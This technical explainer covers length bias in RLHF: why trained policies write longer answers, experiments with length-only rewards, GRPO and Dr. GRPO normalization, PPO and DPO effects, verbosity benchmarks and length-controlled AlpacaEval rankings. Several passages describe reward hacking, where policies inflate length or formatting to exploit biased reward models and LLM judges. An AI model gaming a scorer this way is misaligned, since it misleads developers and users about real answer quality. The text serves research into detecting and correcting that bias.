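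The SFT and PPO answers on WebGPT and Stack also overlapped little in length, so the researchers repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the usual KL penalty, which stay closer to the SFT model. For these policies, the non-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the non-length gain rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 while the total gain shrank to 0.20, so the rise in share overstates the improvement.

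Singhal and colleagues say a length limit is the likely reason for the high non-length share on Stack. Stack answers could have at most 256 tokens in training and evaluation. The SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens, and after PPO practically all answers reached the limit, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more. With a higher limit, the total gain would probably have been larger and the non-length share smaller. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

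Two WebGPT examples in the paper show what the added tokens contained. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy wrote a long paragraph listing discomfort, safety, personal preference and medical conditions, and concluding that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added several sentences of loosely related explanation. A reward gain from length can therefore accompany a real improvement. The non-length share doesn't measure how often this happens, because it is calculated from reward rather than answer quality.

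### A reward that only counts tokens

If length accounts for most of the gain, a policy trained on length alone should do about as well as one trained on a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model in PPO with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. As a simpler baseline, the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's mean length in tokens and its win rate over the SFT model, as judged by the simulated annotators.

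| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward came within two points of the reward model's win rate on every dataset. With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment did not detect a difference between the two.

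However, length alone did not produce these win rates. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-only policy's answer but did no better than an ordinary SFT answer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty matters because repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and is therefore penalized, so a policy that must write more while staying close to that model is pushed towards fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, answers were longer but won less often on both datasets, which supports this explanation.

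The penalty can't explain why the longest of eight did badly, though, because those answers also stay close to the SFT model. Picking one answer out of eight shifts the distribution by at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, in KL divergence. A more likely reason is that the longest of eight answers to one prompt is an outlier, often long because the model digressed or failed to stop. Selecting by length only finds such outliers, while training can change how the policy writes on every prompt. The experiment did not test this explanation.

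The simulated annotators may have favored length, in which case every win rate above 50% in the table is too high. This bias is less of a concern when comparing the length-only policy with the longest of eight on WebGPT and RLCD, because the shorter answers won more often. The annotators must have preferred those answers for some quality other than token count, and training on token count produced that quality. On Stack, all four methods that brought answers to about 250 tokens won 57% to 59% of comparisons. Either a judge that rewards length or technical questions that need fuller answers would produce that pattern.

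A win rate over the SFT model is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned anything about quality from the reward model. To support that claim, a developer can train a second policy on a length-only reward and show that the original policy beats it.

### Human comparisons at equal length

Human raters can also favor longer text, and researchers adjusted for this before chatbots were common. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared these summaries with the posters' own. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts whose original summary had 24 to 48 tokens, but the models still learned to write longer summaries.

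To estimate what the labelers would have chosen at equal length, they fitted a logistic regression that included the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. In its simplest form,

P(policy's summary preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + c × ln(L_policy / L_reference))))

where c measures the pull of length and a is the policy's advantage without it. At equal lengths the logarithm is zero and only a remains. Suppose a is 0.62, c is 1.25, and the policy's summaries are 20% longer than the reference summaries. The raw preference rate is then 70%, and the length-controlled rate is 65%.

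These invented coefficients match the size of the effect Stiennon and colleagues found. Controlling for length lowered the preference for their trained policies by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of that policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

That third may overstate what length contributed on its own. The labelers also rated summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the trained policies beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. Covering more of a post takes more words, and the regression counts any preference that increases with length as an effect of length. The paper acknowledges that the right length depends on how a reader weighs conciseness against coverage.

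Length explained much less of the gain here than on WebGPT, but the one-third figure is a share of human preference, while Singhal and colleagues' 98% is a share of reward. The target length for summaries was also under 48 tokens, which left the policy little room to lengthen them. A second comparison in the same paper didn't use a regression. On news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, trained only on Reddit posts, nearly matched a model fine-tuned on news summaries when their summaries had similar lengths.

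*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) controlled for length in its instructions to labelers instead. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other had 200, labelers were told to treat those lengths as the summaries' respective limits and choose the one that used its space better. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments, so the researchers did not adjust the results. However, under this method a longer summary gets no credit for facts that the shorter one had no room for. The method is better for comparing writing skill than for choosing which summary to give a reader.

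### How a slight preference can double the length

A small skew toward longer answers in the preference data can lead to a large increase in length after training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained T5 models, an older family from Google, on the same kind of Reddit summaries. The preferred summaries in their data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but RLHF doubled the length of the policy's summaries, making them much longer than the preferred ones. The longest string that a summary shared with its source post also doubled in length, so the policy was copying more.

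The optimum of the RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Suppose the SFT model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward rises by c points per token and depends on nothing else. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / β), which keeps the spread of lengths the same and moves the mean:

increase in mean length = c × σ² / β

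If summaries start with a mean length of 30 tokens and a standard deviation of 10, a reward slope of 0.01 points per token and a β of 0.04 raise the mean by 25 tokens, to 55. Yet the same slope implies that raters prefer the longer of two summaries that differ by 5 tokens only 51% of the time, a skew few developers would notice in their data.

The policy in this experiment was trained on the average score of five reward models, each pretrained from a different random seed. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, and it improved the policies overall, but it did not prevent longer answers because all five models gave them higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the scores in such a group tend to differ on borderline cases, but the differences understate the uncertainty about text far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong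 direction.

Whether training makes answers longer or shorter depends on the reward. When a news summarizer was trained to be factually consistent with its source, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less that could be wrong.

A high non-length share does not prove that the answers got better. In a dialogue task from the same paper, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after RLHF the policy wrote lists about half the time. Any reward earned by using list format at the same length counts as non-length gain, even if the content has not improved. Quality at equal length therefore needs a separate check, preferably by a judge that was not trained on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the same data as the policy's reward model could miss declines that an independent language model detected.

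### Penalizing length during training

If longer answers were mostly padding, a length penalty should shorten them with little loss in quality. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in the GRPO runs described earlier, which subtracted a fixed number of points from the reward per 100 tokens. They trained four policies per setting, each with a different random seed. The table gives the averages, with 95% intervals for TriviaQA.

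| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean tokens | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 192 | 56% | 81% | 60% |
| None | 204 | 56% (53–58%) | 80% | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 | 52% (47–57%) | 82% | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 | 41% (29–52%) | 84% | 62% |

Without a penalty, RLHF lengthened answers by only 6%, so there was little added length to remove. On WebGPT in 2023, it had more than doubled their length. This experiment used a starting model already tuned for chat, a newer reward model and a different update rule, so it can't show which change mattered.

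The milder penalty brought answers back to about their original length. TriviaQA accuracy fell by four points, but the interval still includes the original 56%. The stronger penalty pushed answers well below their original length and clearly reduced accuracy. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the interval runs from 29% to 52% and the four seeds evidently gave quite different results.

The token counts come from general chat prompts. For TriviaQA, the model gave only one answer and the probability that it was correct. This takes few words, so a lack of room is unlikely to explain the errors. The penalty also favors confident wording because expressions of doubt add tokens, and reward models already tend to score confident wording higher. The policy's stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one fell from 72%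 to 65%.

Lamparth and colleagues measured accuracy against answer keys, while Singhal and colleagues used a reward model and simulated annotators. Their results are compatible, since added length can account for most of a reward gain even though forcing the length back down makes answers less accurate. A developer who applies a length penalty can start with one that restores the SFT model's length, and should therefore check the trained policy's factual accuracy and stated confidence.

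### Whether current assistants still write too much

The experiments above used small models trained for research. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 commercial and open assistants (counting reasoning modes separately) on YapBench, a benchmark made up of the brief-answer prompts described earlier. Of the 304 prompts, 60 are unclear or empty messages such as "42" or "fix this", for which the ideal reply is a short question or acknowledgment. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each group, the benchmark takes the median number of characters a model writes beyond the minimal answer, and the model's score is the average of the three medians.

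| Model | Unclear message | Single fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the least wordy. On a factual question, the better recent models wrote only about one short sentence more than needed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of their excess text in reply to unclear messages, where they guessed at what the user might want. GPT-4o instead answered unclear messages briefly and surrounded single lines of code with explanation.

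Borisov and colleagues report that excess length has tended to rise with release date, but the correlation among the 57 models with known dates is only 0.21. If there were no trend, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. Differences between models are far larger than the trend. For example, the overall excess of GLM-4.7 is less than a twentieth of that of GLM-4.5, an earlier model from the same developer. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It left the excess of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost unchanged, halved that of DeepSeek-V3.2 and tripled that of Qwen-Plus.

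In these tests, many assistants available at the end of 2025 wrote more than the prompts needed, though newer models may differ. The tests ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, so the same model may be briefer or wordier in an app. The benchmark does not check whether answers are correct, and an assistant that returned nothing would get a perfect score. It has no prompts for which a long answer is better, but the researchers plan to add some as a control.

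The scores also cannot show how much of the excess comes from RLHF, because the benchmark tests finished assistants. Wordy example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could have the same effect as a biased reward model. A developer with access to both the SFT model and the RLHF-trained policy can separate the two effects by running the prompts on each and subtracting the SFT model's excess from the policy's.

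## Whether the reward or the optimizer makes answers longer

Answers can get longer during training for two reasons. In reward-driven growth, longer answers get higher rewards, so training makes them more common. In optimizer-driven growth, the update rule weights the tokens of long and short answers differently, which makes answers longer regardless of whether longer answers get higher rewards. A better reward model does not fix optimizer-driven growth, so developers need to know which one is making answers longer.

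The direct test is to train the policy again with a different reward and the same update rule, and then with the original reward and a different update rule. Suppose four runs lengthen the average answer by these amounts:

| | Original update rule | Corrected update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +120 tokens | +90 tokens |
| Length-neutral reward | +40 tokens | +5 tokens |

Changing only the reward removes 80 of the 120 tokens, and changing only the update rule removes 30, so the reward is the larger cause in this hypothetical example. All the runs should start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts. Each configuration needs several random seeds, because two runs with identical settings can end at different lengths.

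### Changing PPO and keeping the reward model

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO while keeping their reward models.

- Stronger KL penalty: they raised β from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values hampered convergence.
- Length penalty: they added (1 − L/N) × σ to the reward, where L is the answer's length, N is roughly the SFT model's average length and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. On RLCD, where N was 50 tokens, a 75-token answer lost half a standard deviation.
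- Omission: they dropped answers more than 24 tokens longer than N from training and put other answers from the same batch in their place.
- Reward scaling: they subtracted the recent mean reward from each reward and divided by σ.

The table gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, as judged by simulated annotators.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
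| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Omission | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

In every run that converged, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and the reward ended lower than under standard PPO. The changes helped most on WebGPT, where reward scaling removed 102 tokens with almost no loss in win rate. On RLCD, tripling the KL penalty did not shorten answers. In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training, which suggests that PPO had trouble raising the reward without adding length. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main source of the growth in length.

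The table alone does not establish this. All these runs used the same basic PPO loss, so the update rule itself could have lengthened answers despite the changes. One of those changes, reward scaling, has the same effect on the training objective as multiplying β by σ.

Their runs with other reward models are better evidence. With the reward model trained on length-balanced Stack data, PPO shortened answers from the SFT model's 203 tokens to 148. With the harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell slightly with length, PPO also did not lengthen answers once training had converged, although the outputs eventually looked strange. PPO therefore lengthened answers with some reward models but not with others.

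### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

Most evidence that the optimizer makes answers longer comes from training on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This setup has no learned scorer that could favor length. Yet the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, grew longer throughout training, and researchers often interpreted the growth as a sign of developing reasoning ability. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the growth may come from the GRPO formula.

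Leaving out the limit on step size, GRPO maximizes

(1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t ρ_it A_i

where G is the number of answers in the group, L_i is the length of answer i in tokens and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_it is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Within an answer, each token thus has a weight of A_i / L_i. If half of a group is right, the advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then receives −0.01 per token and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens only −0.001.

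Dividing by length is equivalent to changing the reward. In reinforcement learning, the standard update for a score multiplies that score by the gradient of the answer's log probability. At the first update on a batch, when all the ratios are 1, GRPO multiplies the gradient by A_i / L_i, so it trains the policy as if each answer's score were its advantage divided by its length. This favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. Lengthening a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 from 100 tokens to 1,000 raises its score from −0.01 to −0.001 without making it any more correct, while the same change lowers the score of a right answer with an advantage of +1 from +0.01 to +0.001.

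This doesn't necessarily raise the average length. A group's advantages add up to zero, so when right and wrong answers are equally long, the pressure to shorten the right ones balances the pressure to lengthen the wrong ones. Under the formula, wrong answers should grow longer relative to right ones, which a developer can check by plotting their lengths separately.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training sets make answers longer until the policy solves most questions, because the policy gives more wrong answers on them. The number of wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the positive and negative totals cancel. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

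Using wrong answers in training does seem to make outputs longer in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than with right answers alone.

### Removing the division by length

To correct the formula, Liu and colleagues replace L_i with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens an answer may have, and stop dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". With M as the constant and r_i as the reward, it maximizes

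(1/G) Σ_i (1/M) Σ_t ρ_it (r_i − mean reward of the group)

The table compares the weight per token under the two formulas for a group that is half right, with M set to 1,000.

| Answer | Tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the weights no longer depend on the answer's length. They are also smaller, but a higher learning rate can make up for that.

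Liu and colleagues tested the correction by keeping the reward the same and changing the update rule. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with each rule, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both rules, answers lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and had similar accuracy. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed the same difference in length.

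The experiment shows that the update rule caused part of the growth, but not how much came from dividing by length, because the two formulas also differ in another respect. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' claim that it shortens answers at similar accuracy. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO as only a partial remedy for length bias.

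The division by length also affects research on PPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations and found that all five average the loss over the answer's own tokens, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where all texts fill a fixed-length window and averaging does no harm. One of the five is TRL, the software that Singhal and colleagues used. If the 2023 version of TRL did the same, the loss may have caused some of the growth in answer length in their runs. The loss cannot have been the main cause on Stack, where changing only the preference data reversed the growth.

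### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

The cleanest way to test whether the optimizer makes answers longer is to hold the reward constant, so that length cannot affect it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems. The model never solved them, so it kept receiving a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as its answers grew longer.

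Their explanation combines two features of PPO. The first is how PPO spreads the final reward over earlier tokens. A setting called λ, commonly 0.95, reduces a token's share by 5% for each step back from the end. If R is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before it, the shares add up to about R / (1 − λ), or 20R. The second feature is that the software averages the loss over all L tokens, so for λ below 1

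average loss ≈ −R / (L × (1 − λ))

plus an error that depends on the value model. With R at −0.5, the loss is 0.005 for an answer of 2,000 tokens and 0.0005 for one of 20,000. Longer wrong answers therefore have a lower loss. For a right answer R is positive, and shorter answers have the lower loss. Setting λ to 1 removes the dependence on length, but then errors in the value model add up over the answer and make training unstable.

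The result assumes that R has the same sign as the reward. Once the value model learns to predict −0.5 for these problems, R is close to zero and the effect should fade. The effect is therefore most plausible early in training or when problems are much harder than the value model predicts.

This mechanism also suggests an easy check for RLHF with PPO. A developer can add a constant to all rewards, which leaves every preference unchanged. If answers then lengthen more slowly, the optimizer caused some of the growth. Singhal and colleagues' RLCD policy started with an average reward of +4.4, and its answers still lengthened, although this mechanism predicts that positive rewards shorten answers.

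Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty drove the updates, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter answers incur a smaller penalty. The two update rules changed answer length in opposite directions even though the rewards did not distinguish between answers, so the choice of update rule itself affects length.

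They agree with Liu and colleagues about the direction in which GRPO's formula pushes answer length, but dispute the reasoning. They object that a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so its total loss does not shrink just because it is longer. That is correct for the total loss, but the weight on each token still shrinks. Their own argument is that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the token that ends the answer reduces the loss, which makes the answer more likely to continue. This also happens when the divisor is a constant, so Dr. GRPO does not remove the effect.

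### Negative updates and the end of the answer

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, changed one part of GRPO at a time. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 points, and a correct solution earned another 0.9.

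In their main runs, Park and colleagues did not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. When they restored this division for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened faster and stayed longer, while the reward stalled. They then repeated the run with division twice, once with all negative advantages set to zero and once with all positive ones set to zero. Answer length changed as it had in the run without division when only positive advantages remained, and as it had in the run with division when only negative ones remained. They conclude that the negative updates alone caused the initial growth in length.

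The division mattered so much because the rewards were small. Early on, the model solved almost nothing, so rewards were either 0 or 0.1. Suppose three of four answers earn 0.1 and the fourth earns 0. The fourth is 0.075 below the mean, and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05 turns this into an advantage of −1.5, which is 20 times as large. An update of that size makes every token of the answer less probable, including the end-of-text token that usually follows the solution. Once that token is improbable enough, the model keeps writing after it has given its solution.

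The comparison of runs is good evidence that large negative updates lengthened the answers. The role of the end-of-text token is less certain, because the paper does not report its probability. A developer could test this by recording the token's probability right after the solution and checking whether it falls before the answers lengthen.

These results make it less clear that the division by length is what makes answers longer. In Countdown, restoring the division by the standard deviation was enough to lengthen answers, and Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once. Developers should therefore test each division in a separate run.

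### Length growth under DPO

DPO also lengthens answers, although it uses no separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained DPO policies on their three datasets. The table compares the mean answer lengths, in tokens, from DPO and PPO.

| Dataset | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

Skewed preference pairs could be making answers longer, since the preferred answer is the longer one in more than half of the pairs in all three datasets, but the amount of growth does not follow the amount of skew. Answers grew most on WebGPT, by 64%, though its pairs are the least skewed, and by only 15% on RLCD, whose pairs are the most skewed. Stack's growth of 22% is hard to compare because its answers were already near the 256-token limit.

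*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, both from 2024, deal with length in DPO. The second argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. One way this can happen is that the loss sums log probabilities over all the tokens in an answer without dividing by length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. Raising the log probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.01 raises its total by 3, while lowering every token in the rejected answer by the same amount lowers its total by only 1. With β at 0.1, these changes add 0.3 and 0.1 to the difference in implied reward, so the longer answer has more influence on the loss.

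Summing over tokens makes long answers more probable when the longer answer is preferred and less probable when it is rejected. In balanced data the two effects should roughly cancel, so the sum probably amplifies a length skew in the preference pairs more than it makes answers longer by itself.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* changes how the loss computes an answer's probability to reduce the effect of verbosity. Outputs became 10% to 40% shorter, and performance improved. This does not prove that the original loss caused the excess length, because a loss designed to counter verbosity can also offset a length skew in the preference pairs. To separate the two causes, a developer can train one model with the original loss on length-balanced pairs and another with the changed loss on the original pairs.

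### When longer reasoning helps

Some growth in length is useful, because a model that works through intermediate steps can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Park and colleagues' smaller models first learned to collect the 0.1 points for formatting and answered without any reasoning, so their answers became much shorter. In the successful runs, they later began to write out their reasoning again and went on to solve the puzzles. The reward drove this growth without being biased toward length, because it depended on correctness and the reasoning helped the models answer correctly.

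Length growth caused by the optimizer can also improve accuracy by accident. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to write more will sometimes reach the right answer by continuing, and that training then reinforces the longer solution. So when accuracy and length rise together, that alone doesn't show which came first.

Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers does not show whether the reward or the optimizer makes answers longer. On MATH500, the model that Fatemi and colleagues studied averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. But these averages pool different problems, and hard problems tend to produce both long answers and mistakes, so the comparison is informative only among answers to the same problem.

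A better test is to remove tokens and measure the change in accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues trained the model further with PPO on eight problems that it could sometimes solve.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
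| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The model could answer with about half as many tokens or fewer, but its scores on the mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three points. It became more accurate on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers chose which saved version of the model to report based on its short answers and reasonable accuracy, so the trade-off between length and accuracy may be somewhat worse on new problems.

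### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since they may make the later training runs unnecessary.

1. Plot reward, accuracy and length over the course of training, with separate length curves for right and wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends trying Dr. GRPO when length creeps up and accuracy does not. Growth mainly in wrong answers is a further reason to suspect the optimizer.
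2. Read the code for the loss. Check whether it divides by each answer's own length and whether it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. For PPO, also note the value of λ.
3. Measure the within-prompt correlation between reward and length on the SFT model's answers. A clearly positive value makes reward-driven growth likely.
4. Keep the reward and change the update rule. Replace the division by length in one short run and the division by the standard deviation in another. For DPO, change the loss and keep the pairs.
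5. Keep the update rule and change the reward, for example by using a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs. For DPO, change the pairs and keep the loss. With PPO, a reward model takes extra time to train, so this check comes after the changes to the code.
6. Test whether the remaining growth is useful. Limit answers to their length before training and compare accuracy on the same problems. A hard cut-off exaggerates the loss, because it leaves some answers unfinished, so it is fairer to train the policy briefly under the limit first.

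## Length in chat benchmarks scored by LLM judges

After training, developers usually compare the new policy with other chatbots on a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. If the judge favors long answers, added length raises the policy's score, regardless of why the answers got longer. Many benchmarks publish their answers and verdicts, so outsiders can check for this effect without running a model.

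### How to audit a benchmark

1. Fit a regression that predicts each verdict from the two systems and the difference in length between their answers.
2. Recompute the ranking with that difference set to zero and see which systems move.
3. Find pairs that people have also judged, and count the disagreements in each direction.

For the first step, let z be the scaled difference in length between an answer from system A and one from system B. Then

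P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + c × z)))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the systems and c is the pull of length. Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to systems instead of answers. If c is 0.5 and the systems are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one unit of z wins 62% of the time.

The regression has to include the strengths because better chatbots may also write more. If they do, a regression on length alone would give a positive c even if the judge ignored length. With the strengths included, c depends on whether a system does better on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. Even then, c doesn't measure only bias, since a system may write more on the subjects it knows best.

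The third step compares the judge with people, who have their own preference for length. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 580 of 1,000 pairs. In 200 pairs they chose the shorter answer and the judge chose the longer one, and in 140 pairs it was the other way round. The judge then chose the longer answer 60 times more often than people did, or 640 times in all. In general,

(people shorter, judge longer) − (people longer, judge shorter) = judge's longer choices − people's longer choices

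so equal counts mean that the judge favors length exactly as much as people do, however often the two disagree.

### Early evidence from AlpacaEval

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared 13-billion-parameter Llama models, each fine-tuned on different data. GPT-4 judged their AlpacaEval answers against those of an older OpenAI model, davinci-003. Win rates ranged from 3.2% to 70.5% and had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Repeating a sentence adds no unique tokens, so this measure captures variety as well as length, and the result also fits the information-mass account.

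The models ranked differently on other tasks. The model trained on worked reasoning solved 40% of the GSM8K problems but won only 6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, while one trained on GPT-4's answers solved 16.5% and won 63.1%. The paper says GPT-4 was probably not just counting unique tokens, but concludes that such scores do not measure capability alone. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model had a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), but human annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

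A correlation across models cannot show how one model's score changes when it writes more, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models with prompts asking for concise answers, for as much detail as possible, or for neither. By then a GPT-4 Turbo preview wrote the baseline answers, and the judge was also based on GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the paper's regression predicts for a model whose answers are as long as the baseline's.

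| Model | Concise | Concise, length-controlled | Standard | Standard, length-controlled | Verbose | Verbose, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
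| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by up to 41 points. With standard prompts, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4 scored almost the same, but Claude 2.1 scored almost nine points higher than the standard GPT-4 when told to be verbose. Anyone comparing models on such a leaderboard therefore needs to know how each one was prompted.

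Length accounts for more of this effect in some models than in others. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing raw and length-controlled scores, because the same length bias moves a win rate more near 50% than near 10%. Log-odds, the logarithm of wins over losses, avoid this problem. On that scale, controlling for length removes about 78% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose scores, but only about 42% of Claude 2.1's. The remaining gap may reflect better answers, or a length effect that the regression missed.

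### Which systems move when length enters the regression

Dubois and colleagues applied the same regression to the whole AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024. They estimated a separate pull of length for each system and added a term for the difficulty of each instruction. They also compressed large differences in length, on the assumption that the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. These are some of the largest movements, with average answer length in characters:

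| System | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

Before the adjustment, the Snorkel model led Claude 3 Opus by almost six points with answers nearly twice as long, but afterwards it trailed by more than ten. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias. The exploitation may not have been deliberate, since a reward model that favors length would have the same effect.

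The unadjusted ranking already had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers. Controlling for length raised the correlation to 0.98. A benchmark can thus order most systems sensibly and still place some of them many ranks too high or too low.

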